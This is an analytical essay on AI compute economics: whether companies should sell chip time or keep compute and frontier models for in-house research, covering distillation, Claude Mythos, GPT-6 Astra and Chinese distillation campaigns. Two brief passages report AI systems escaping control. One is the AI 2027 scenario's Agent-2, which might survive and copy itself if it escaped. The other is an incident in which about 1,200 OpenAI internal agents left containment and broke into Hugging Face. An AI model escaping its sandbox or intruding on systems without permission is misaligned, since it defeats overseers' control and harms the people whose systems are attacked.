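The test assumes that money can buy chips, which were often hard to get in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size is growing 3.4-fold.

The supply side of the analysis estimates how many tokens Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran a large open model called Kimi K2.6. The estimate is based on how long the chips would take to read a request and write the answer, corrected against 111 real test runs. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if requests were short, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common when an agent works through a large body of code.

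Estimates of demand are rougher. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the upper end, coding agents alone would need more tokens than the world's newest chips could produce. The number of tokens processed has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across the industry, but nobody outside the companies knows how many came from small, cheap models.

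A shortage raises the first three numbers in the test: what customers pay for a chip's time, what the company pays to rent another chip, and how long it waits to get one. Anthropic's accounts, for example, show that its quarterly revenue rose by about $3.15 for each extra dollar it spent on compute between the first and second quarters of 2026. Between the second and third, when it was buying expensive short-term compute, revenue rose by only $1.25 for each extra dollar. Price cuts, which Anthropic estimates reduced its revenue by $600 million, explain a little of the fall, and some of the new compute went to research. But $1.25 is not far above the level at which selling chip time to pay for more compute stops making sense.

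If every suitable chip already has a user, a company can get more only by outbidding someone. Outbidding a business that was using the chips for advertising speeds up the world's AI research. Outbidding another AI developer is still worthwhile for the winner, but it shortens the takeoff less because the other developer's research slows down.

Some chips do become available to rent. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers who arrange chip rentals describe AI start-ups that seem to have committed to more servers than they now need. But in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply, so developers with too few customers are probably renting chips to those with too many. Every such rental shortens L for the buyer and shows that the seller didn't think using the chips for its own research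 was worth giving up the rent.

### When investors pay instead

A company can also pay for chips with money from investors. According to Sacra, Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. Together, those two rounds brought in nearly three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, which was $33.2 billion.

Lenders have also been willing to finance compute ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to spend $50 billion on American data centres and chips. Anthropic's revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Nearly $50 billion of debt has since gone into the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply.

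The largest piece is $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the loans. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the other $4.5 billion, which has no such promise, pays 8.5 per cent. A further $15.2 billion is paying for five data centres, with Google backing the rent.

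Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit compute in the near term. If so, the case for selling during a takeoff is weaker, because a company could keep its chips for research and borrow money instead. But the lenders who financed Anthropic's chips were counting on future revenue. They relied on Anthropic alone to repay only 13 per cent of the loans, and on Broadcom for the rest. A company that turned customers away would have to persuade lenders that much larger sales would follow. Some investors might believe that of a company close to superintelligence, but others would worry that its income had stopped.

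Borrowing money doesn't shorten the wait for chips, either. The chip loans pay out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the machines arrive. But early finance lets a company order chips before it has the revenue, so that they are there when the takeoff begins.

### Falling prices and the danger of buying too much

The ratio r/c could fall as supply catches up. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans argues that the 2026 shortage is temporary.

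Evans notes that a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending is coming, and that the year's surge in demand came mostly from software development. He expects model companies to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity.

A chip can earn as much as before when tokens get cheaper, provided it produces enough more useful answers. If it produces ten times as many, it can sell each for a tenth of the price and earn the same. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and AI companies' revenue has soared in the same period. Revenue per chip falls when competition pushes prices down faster than efficiency improves. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese models, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first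 time last quarter*. If margins shrank until r was barely above c, sales would pay for little more than the chips that serve customers.

A glut would also help buyers by lowering rental prices and waiting times. A company with a clear lead would gain most, because it could keep charging high prices for the best model while paying less for chips. The top US companies are so closely matched that few could count on this advantage.

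A company also risks ordering chips that customers never pay for. Amodei set out the arithmetic in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and if that continued it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. The company would have to commit to the compute long before it knew whether the revenue would come. If it bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

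Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is fairly sure that very capable AI is coming soon, but much less sure when it will bring in revenue. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after such AI arrives, though he could "even stretch it to five years". Anthropic therefore bought less compute than it would need in the best case and accepted that it might have to turn customers away.

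A company that buys too much compute has what Amodei called "all the compute for research in the world" but no profit. It can recover by moving research chips back to serving customers within weeks, if there are customers for them. Research compute is therefore a kind of insurance that lets a company order more chips than it would risk ordering if each had only one use.

Patel thought Amodei was being too careful for someone with his views. He argued that if customers were slow to adopt a "country of geniuses", an AI company could use it for AI research. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei granted "some gain", but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

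### Is most of AI's value outside research?

Keeping a chip for research makes sense only if the research is worth more than a customer would have paid to use the chip. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives reasons to doubt that it usually will be.

They start with research's past contribution to economic growth. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Privately funded research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and private and public research together accounted for 0.4 points, or about a fifth. About half of the growth came from workers having more and better equipment. American businesses and governments also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI that could do ordinary jobs would have a far larger market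 than one that could only do research. A company that does research also keeps only part of the benefit, because others learn from its work.

Erdil and Barnett's second argument is that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, and would probably have been doing many of them for some time. Researchers do much more than reason. Erdil and Barnett judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. They also doubt that AI research could keep accelerating by itself, because more thinking can't fully replace experiments. They advise AI companies to build agents for everyday office work.

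*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the economic argument but expects AI research to be among the first jobs automated. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so they are worth replacing even with an AI that is expensive to run. Brilliance matters more in their work than avoiding mistakes, since one good idea can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations would prevent the automation, and AI companies know this job better than any other. The reply also distinguishes economic value from strategic value, since automating AI research, chip design or weapons research might add less to growth than automating office work but still do more for a country's power.

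The reply is stronger on timing. Unlike medical scientists, AI researchers mostly don't handle samples or toxic materials. By August 2026, the whole market for generative AI was only about a thousandth the size of the world economy, according to You and Bye's figures. Yet METR's study of Anthropic, which began that month, found that AI was already speeding up AI research, long before it had taken over most ordinary work.

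Erdil and Barnett are more convincing about what earns money. Customers paid for agents that write software, and that revenue bought much of the compute used for the faster research. You and Bye describe this as a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which leads to better AI.

Their view also changes r and T in the break-even test. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, with compute as the main driver of progress, r keeps rising as agents learn more jobs, and the takeoff lasts for years. Even data centres could then be built in time, and a company that sold most of its compute could end up with more research than one that kept it. If the reply is right and AI research takes off first, T may be only a few months. The best time to sell would then be before the takeoff, and a company would have to recognise when the takeoff had started in order to stop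 selling.

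## Keeping the best model in-house and selling a smaller one

A company short of chips can keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a smaller one that costs much less to run. OpenBrain does this through most of AI 2027's takeoff. As of late 2026, real companies still sold their best models within weeks or months of first using them, and the longest recent delay had more to do with security than with saving a model for research.

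### What OpenBrain releases, and when

In AI 2027, OpenBrain brings out three public models between early 2026 and July 2027, each time because competitors are catching up.

| Date | Best model inside OpenBrain | Best model on sale | What prompts a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Agent-0 | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | Several rivals match Agent-0, one with a model anyone can download |
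| Late 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1, plus the cheaper Agent-1-mini | Rivals seem to be catching up again |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | Rivals come close to what OpenBrain had in January |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | |

Both mini models cost a tenth as much as the full-size versions. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3 but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee and far ahead of anything else on the market.

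OpenBrain's official reason for withholding Agent-2 is safety. Its safety team has found that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. *AI 2027* puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing this decision, and adds that the company really wants to focus on its own AI research, which Agent-2 makes three times as fast.

Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its July release and find that, after some extra training on biological weapons data, it can give amateurs alarmingly good instructions. OpenBrain releases it anyway. The model resists misuse as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers, but the more important difference from January is that rivals are close.

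If a company keeps each model in-house until its rivals catch up, its public models will lag its internal ones by about the length of its lead, which is 3 to 9 months for OpenBrain. The top US companies are much closer together, so under the same policy their public models would lag by weeks.

The gap in capability can still be large. In the four months between Agent-3's first appearance and Agent-3-mini's release, the research progress multiplier rises from 4 to about 10, so OpenBrain makes between 16 and 40 months of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* makes a similar point about people who work at AI companies, whose two-month lead over the public could mean knowing far more during an intelligence explosion than in normal times.

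### How a company makes a smaller model

The usual method is distillation, in which a company trains a small network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). It goes roughly like this:

1. The company collects prompts like the ones its customers send.
2. The teacher answers them. The company can let it think for a long time, or have it try each prompt several times and keep the best answer.
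3. The student trains on the answers until it would write much the same text.
4. In many versions, the student then writes its own answers and the teacher scores them. This corrects mistakes that the student makes and the teacher wouldn't.

The third step works better if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary text shows only which token did come next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which others were nearly right. For each token, training tries to reduce

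loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. A student that gives them 60, 30 and 10 has a loss of 0.60, and by matching the teacher it would get down to 0.38. From one sentence it learns the right answer and also how tempting each wrong one is. The company that owns the teacher always has these probabilities, whereas an outsider may see only the text.

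Because the student has fewer parameters than the teacher, it tends to keep common skills but lose rare facts and the hardest reasoning. Small losses also add up over a long task. If the teacher gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the student 98 per cent, the teacher completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time and the student only 13 per cent. An agent can notice and fix some of its mistakes, so the real difference is probably smaller. But AI research consists largely of long tasks, so a distilled model can be a good product for most customers and still be much less useful for research.

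Distillation itself takes few chips. By Dean's figures for 2027, 100,000 H100e of inference chips running a very large model could generate 5 trillion tokens in about three days. He thinks OpenAI got that many from its unreleased Orion model in 2024. By comparison, OpenBrain has an average of about 1.8 million H100e serving customers in 2027.

OpenBrain also uses distillation to improve its best model, in a process called iterated distillation and amplification. It first gets better answers than usual from a model by using extra compute, for instance to let the model think longer or to run many copies in parallel. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. Some of the text generated this way could probably help train Agent-3-mini too, so research and the product wouldn't have to compete for the chips used to generate it.

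### What a cheaper model does for the shortage of chips

Suppose again that a chip-hour costs $2 to run and that a customer pays $5 for what the large model produces in that hour. A smaller model that costs a tenth as much per token produces ten times as many tokens in the same hour. If the company sells them at a fifth of the large model's price per token, the hour brings in $10. Revenue per chip-hour doubles, and profit rises from $3 to $8.

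This can change whether the chip should go to research or to customers. If an hour of research on the chip is worth $8 to the company, the company should choose research over serving the large model, which brings in $5, but not over serving the small one, which brings in $10.

The gain comes entirely from cutting the price by less than the cost, so strong competition between small models could wipe it out.

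Customers also have to buy many more tokens. The next table shows what happens to a company that used 1,000 chips to serve the large model and then switches all its customers to the small one.

| Tokens customers buy, compared with before | Revenue, compared with before | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 times | 1,000 |
| 5 times | The same | 500 |
| 2 times | 0.4 times | 200 |

The first row requires demand to rise tenfold when the price falls by 80 per cent, a price elasticity of about 1.4. That seems possible in a year like 2026, when customers wanted more tokens than companies could supply. The second row may suit a company in a takeoff better, because the company would keep all its revenue and get half of the chips back for research.

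How much that helps depends on what share of the company's chips served customers. Half of OpenBrain's customer compute in late 2027 is about 975,000 H100e. Moving it to research would add 8 per cent to research compute and, in Gan's formula with e set to 1/2, make research about 4 per cent faster. A company that split its compute evenly between customers and research, like OpenAI in 2025, would get 50 per cent more research compute from the same move, making research 22 per cent faster.

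For OpenBrain, the small model matters more because it makes mass sales possible. If all the chips serving customers in late 2027 run Agent-3-mini, producing the same number of tokens with Agent-3 would take 19.5 million H100e, more than the 15 million OpenBrain has in total.

#### Real price lists

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million output tokens for the full model and $2 for GPT-5 mini, a fifth as much. Anthropic's prices differed less near the top of its range in autumn 2026. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026) lists the company's best public model, Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20.

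Opus 5.5 came out only three weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for both generations on 15 measures, and Opus 5.5 did better than Fable 5.1 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, on 14 of them. However, Anthropic had switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards for three of those tests. The next large model, Fable 5.2, then took back most of the lead. So a company can charge extra for its largest model only until its own cheaper line catches up, which may not take long.

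In the same scores, the cheaper model, Opus 5.5, falls further behind on some tests than on others. It scored 64 per cent on a test of reading charts, compared with 73 for Fable 5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, they scored 21 and 41. This fits the idea that small weaknesses add up over long tasks, though Opus 5.5 may not be a distilled model. List prices don't reveal running costs, so outsiders can't tell which model earns more per chip.

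### The case for keeping the best model to yourself

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to sell their most advanced systems less and less, and to use some only in-house for their whole working life. They gave economic and strategic reasons.

The economic reason to keep the best model in-house is that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. If a company could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, the money it makes from selling access to its models might look small compared with the value of the extra research. The strategic reason is that the first company to build AI that matches people at nearly everything might take a lead that no rival could overcome. A company that believes this has little reason to sell a strong model before it has a clearly winning one. Selling would let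 rivals use the model and would show them how far ahead the company was.

The argument about researchers is a good reason to use a model in-house, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing to sell it. A company can run as many copies as it has chips for, so selling the model doesn't take it away from researchers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* quotes Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Anthropic sold Claude the whole time. The argument supports exclusive use only when chips are scarce, and selling customers a smaller model eases that scarcity because it needs fewer chips. The strategic reasons apply even when chips are plentiful, but only to a company that is ahead, since other companies have nothing to hide from their rivals.

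For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would sell models that could do AI research or keep them in-house. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models in-house, a fifth expected companies to sell them, and the others thought it would depend on the company or the government. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the danger of helping competitors, ten mentioned limited compute, and six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous abilities. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the answers are more useful as a list of arguments than as a forecast.

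One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of compute might do the work of human researchers paid $1 million. By comparison, Anthropic took in perhaps $250,000 to $430,000 for each $100,000 it spent on serving customers in the third quarter of 2026, depending on what share of its spending went to customers, which its accounts narrow only to a range. Companies should stop selling if the guess held for every chip, but it can only hold for the first automated researchers a company runs. Once a company has hundreds of thousands of them, most are waiting for experiments, and an additional one is worth much less than a human researcher's salary.

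Another interviewee expected companies to do as OpenBrain does, training a very large model, keeping it in-house because it is uneconomical to serve and rivals could copy it, and selling cheaper models distilled from it.

### The case for selling it

The most common argument on the other side, made by ten of the interviewees, was financial. "Holding a model back is expensive," one start-up founder told Field and colleagues, because companies have to keep raising billions from investors who want to see revenue grow. One exception is Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence and has found investors anyway. A company with OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute bills would find it much harder to do the same.

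A distilled model weakens this argument if it is good enough to keep customers. OpenBrain's model is good enough because its nearest rivals are months behind. In a closer race, a rival could draw customers away from the small model by offering its own full-size one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, so a company that left its public model unchanged for much longer would be competing with free alternatives.

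Early history suggests that a company can lose potential users to a competitor by delaying a release. Stix and colleagues recount that an Anthropic employee later said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and now serves around a billion people, while Anthropic makes most of its money from large business customers. Releasing first probably helped OpenAI a lot, though it wasn't the only cause of this difference.

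Outside users also learn things about a model that its makers don't. Stix and colleagues note that models on sale usually go through more rounds of testing and get feedback from a wider range of people, while a company that only uses a model in-house may discover its faults when something goes wrong. Several interviewees added that AI companies know little about other industries, so customers will find valuable uses that the company would have missed. A company that sells only a smaller model still gets feedback, but much of it doesn't apply to its best model. Releasing the best model probably helps with recruitment too, since many researchers want people to use what they build.

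Seven interviewees thought the government would intervene if a company kept such a model to itself, and one at a frontier company said "the FBI would raid them". OpenBrain guards against this by briefing officials early, but it doesn't tell the public or foreign governments. It had promised Britain's AI safety institute access to models before deployment, but then took this to mean only external deployment. When a whistleblower reveals Agent-4 in October 2027, Congress issues subpoenas, allies complain that they have been shown only obsolete models, and the White House puts its own people on the company's oversight committee.

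### Claude Mythos, the clearest real case

In 2026, Anthropic held back a model that it could have sold. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely within the company on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available.

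Anthropic's stated reason was mainly cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that 12 founding partners and about 40 other operators got access, paying $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations.

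Anthropic released the same class of model to the public on 9 June under the name Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but it reroutes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. It does the same with requests that look like attempts to distil it. At least 95 per cent of sessions had no requests rerouted, according to early data in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic expected to block some harmless scientific and security work.

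Anthropic waited 15 weeks and then sold its largest model with some abilities restricted, instead of selling a smaller one. Such restrictions address misuse but don't save chips.

Security explains this delay best. Anthropic's stated reason isn't enough evidence by itself, since OpenBrain also cites safety for keeping Agent-2, but Anthropic's later actions fit what it said. It let dozens of outside organisations use the model after six weeks, and it sold the full-size version to everyone once it had safeguards. It did so while, by its own account, it led OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. A company trying to protect a research lead would have waited for its rivals to get closer, as OpenBrain does. Anthropic also withheld the model in April by choice, since its scaling policy (its rules for managing the risks of more capable models) didn't require it to.

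Cost and capacity probably played a part. Mythos Preview was probably expensive to serve, since its price was five times that of Opus, and Anthropic was short of chips. Cost alone wouldn't have kept the public out, because Anthropic could have offered the model to everyone at the partners' price, even if few people bought it. The price fell quickly. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus in June, which would be $10 and $50 if the price of Opus hadn't changed since April. By late 2026, vetted customers paid $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. Either the model became much cheaper to run, or Anthropic had set the first price high partly to ration it. Either way, a release in April would have taken more chips from other uses than one in June.

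The evidence that Anthropic wanted to reserve the model for research is weak. Its staff did use it for their own work during those 15 weeks, and they would have had fewer chips if the public had been using it too. But the company concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not sped up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Having the model to itself therefore probably gave Anthropic only a modest advantage.

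US export controls caused a further delay by forcing Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time. Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations only after officials agreed.

### OpenAI's research models

OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra on hard problems before customers could buy it. By its release in September 2026, the model had "already helped solve long-standing open problems" in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Altman had shown it to policymakers in Washington about five weeks earlier, according to a report by The Information cited in *刚刚，OpenAI全新模型Astra曝光* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

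Some outsiders guessed that Astra was also the model that had settled a famous question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI announced that result in May, so if the guess was right, the company had some version of Astra more than three months before releasing it.

The reasons for Astra's wait are less clear than for Mythos's. Astra was still in testing in late July, and one person familiar with the plans expected it to be among the first models the federal government would review before release. Security also held up a later model, GPT-6.1. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported at the end of September that it would probably come out late.

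A dangerous model can still do harm when a company keeps it in-house. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on cybersecurity tests, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out because containment failed, and a decision not to sell them would not have prevented that. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons should also restrict its own use of it.

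### How long the gap has been

Companies seldom publish the date when they start using a model, so some of these gaps are only minimums.

| Model | Known internal use before general release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 6 months |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates voices | More than a year |
| GPT-5 (2025) | At least 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos and Fable 5 (2026) | 15 weeks, with selected partners using it after 6 |
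| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At least 5 weeks |

The GPT-5 figure is the length of time that METR had access to the model before release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) take it as a sign that internal-only periods have become shorter since GPT-4, but note that OpenAI may have been testing GPT-5 for longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* adds Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to the models that companies apparently used internally before selling them.

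The gap is not clearly growing in months, but it may be growing in the amount of progress it represents. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026, 15 weeks brings as much progress as 30 weeks used to, slightly more than GPT-4's six-month gap. Mythos Preview appeared before METR's study, when the pace was probably slower, so this calculation overstates the gap that spring.

Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to sell models that greatly speed up AI research, because selling them would help competitors. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic was still selling its best model to the public. The most likely explanation is that the leading companies were in a close race, so this could change if one company pulled well ahead or if all the leaders held back at once.

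Outsiders would have trouble noticing the change at first, because every company tests its models before release and most are short of chips. The clearest sign would be a company that kept selling only its small model even though it had working safeguards and enough capacity to serve its largest one.

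## What a released model gives away to rival developers

Competitors can get access to any model that a company sells to the public. Some buy access openly, while others go through resellers or use accounts in false names. Their gains depend on how they use the model, and keeping it in-house prevents only some of those gains.

| Channel | What a rival gets | What it still needs | Does keeping the model in-house prevent this? |
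|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's outputs | Worked examples of reasoning, coding and tool use | A good model of its own to train, and chips | Yes |
| Using the model for AI research | AI labour that runs on the seller's chips | Compute for experiments | Yes |
| Learning that something is possible | Confidence that a line of research will pay off | The method | Only if the company also keeps its results secret |
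| Stealing the weights | The model itself | Chips to run it | No, but there are fewer copies to steal |

Nearly all the public evidence is about the first channel. The second may matter more in a takeoff, because a customer who buys an agent that can do AI research also gets part of the seller's research speed-up.

### What Chinese developers took in 2026

Anthropic published two sets of accusations in 2026, the first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* in February and the second in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September. The table gives the number of exchanges, each made up of one request and Claude's answer.

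| Developer | Period | Exchanges | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Before late February | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use |
| DeepSeek | Before late February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and Claude's grading of answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Improved versions of its own users' coding sessions |
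| Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning on long tasks, software engineering, low-level code for AI chips |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in the February disclosure. Anthropic may have become better at spotting such campaigns, so the real growth could be smaller.

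These developers most wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Training on those steps teaches a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full text from customers for this reason, but some of the campaigns recovered it anyway.

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before it stopped the campaign. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no technical evidence for this. Google has reported a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI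 complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Copying can start as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy its models, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

These are large numbers of requests but modest amounts of text. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. Long coding tasks could take ten times as many. On those assumptions, Alibaba got between 150 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, compared with the 5 trillion that Dean thinks OpenAI got from Orion in 2024. At Opus 4.7's price of $25 per million output tokens, Alibaba's tokens would have cost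 between $4 million and $38 million, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Anthropic therefore has almost no financial reason to want this business, and some of the accounts used stolen payment details.

#### How the accused companies answered

Most of the companies said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times in June, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported an earlier version of the charge against it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

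Moonshot responded in July to speculation about how it had made its new model, Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited new designs for the network and its training, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. His denial is consistent with Anthropic's later allegation that Moonshot used some of Claude's outputs as training data. At about the same time, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to make K3.

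China's commerce ministry went further. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry rejected all the accusations as baseless and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models too.

### How much ability passes through outputs

Two experiments from early 2025 show that a small model can learn a lot from a larger one's written reasoning. Both tested the small models on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

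In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples made with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 73 per cent of the test problems, compared with 80 per cent for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same small model by reinforcement learning instead, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the right answers. That version solved only 47 per cent, so training on R1's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

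In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a model that had already been through general training and trained it further on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. It went from solving 8 of the 30 problems to solving 15, compared with 18 for the Gemini model.

Neither result shows that a thousand answers can recreate a frontier model. The student models were capable before this training, and the examples probably taught them to use knowledge they already had. Mathematics problems also have clear answers, unlike much of the work that agents do. Both teams had the full reasoning, so a rival that gets only summaries would probably learn less.

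In its own experiments on agent tasks, coding and reasoning, Anthropic found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the training examples contain little about either, presumably because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic hasn't published figures for these gains, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

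### How much of the catch-up is copying?

People disagree about whether distillation is the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind. The US agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and Anthropic attributes their progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. But *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers said evidence for the charge against K3 was lacking, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. They said this in July, before Anthropic published the details of Moonshot's campaign.

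OpenAI's doubts about distillation carry the most weight because the company had good reason to blame copying. 李 reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, while attacking the release of such models for anyone to download. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

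The agencies' advisory also gets its dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right as written.

A Moonshot employee made a similar point about K3. He said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so a copy would have set a world record for speed (quoted in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is far too short to develop and pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, though it could be enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in a last round of training.

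Huang gave 20 trillion tokens as an example of how much data a model like K3 learns from. At 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would be 0.1 to 1.2 per cent of that. A small amount of excellent data can matter a great deal late in training, as the *s1* experiment shows, but it can't replace the rest of the training data.

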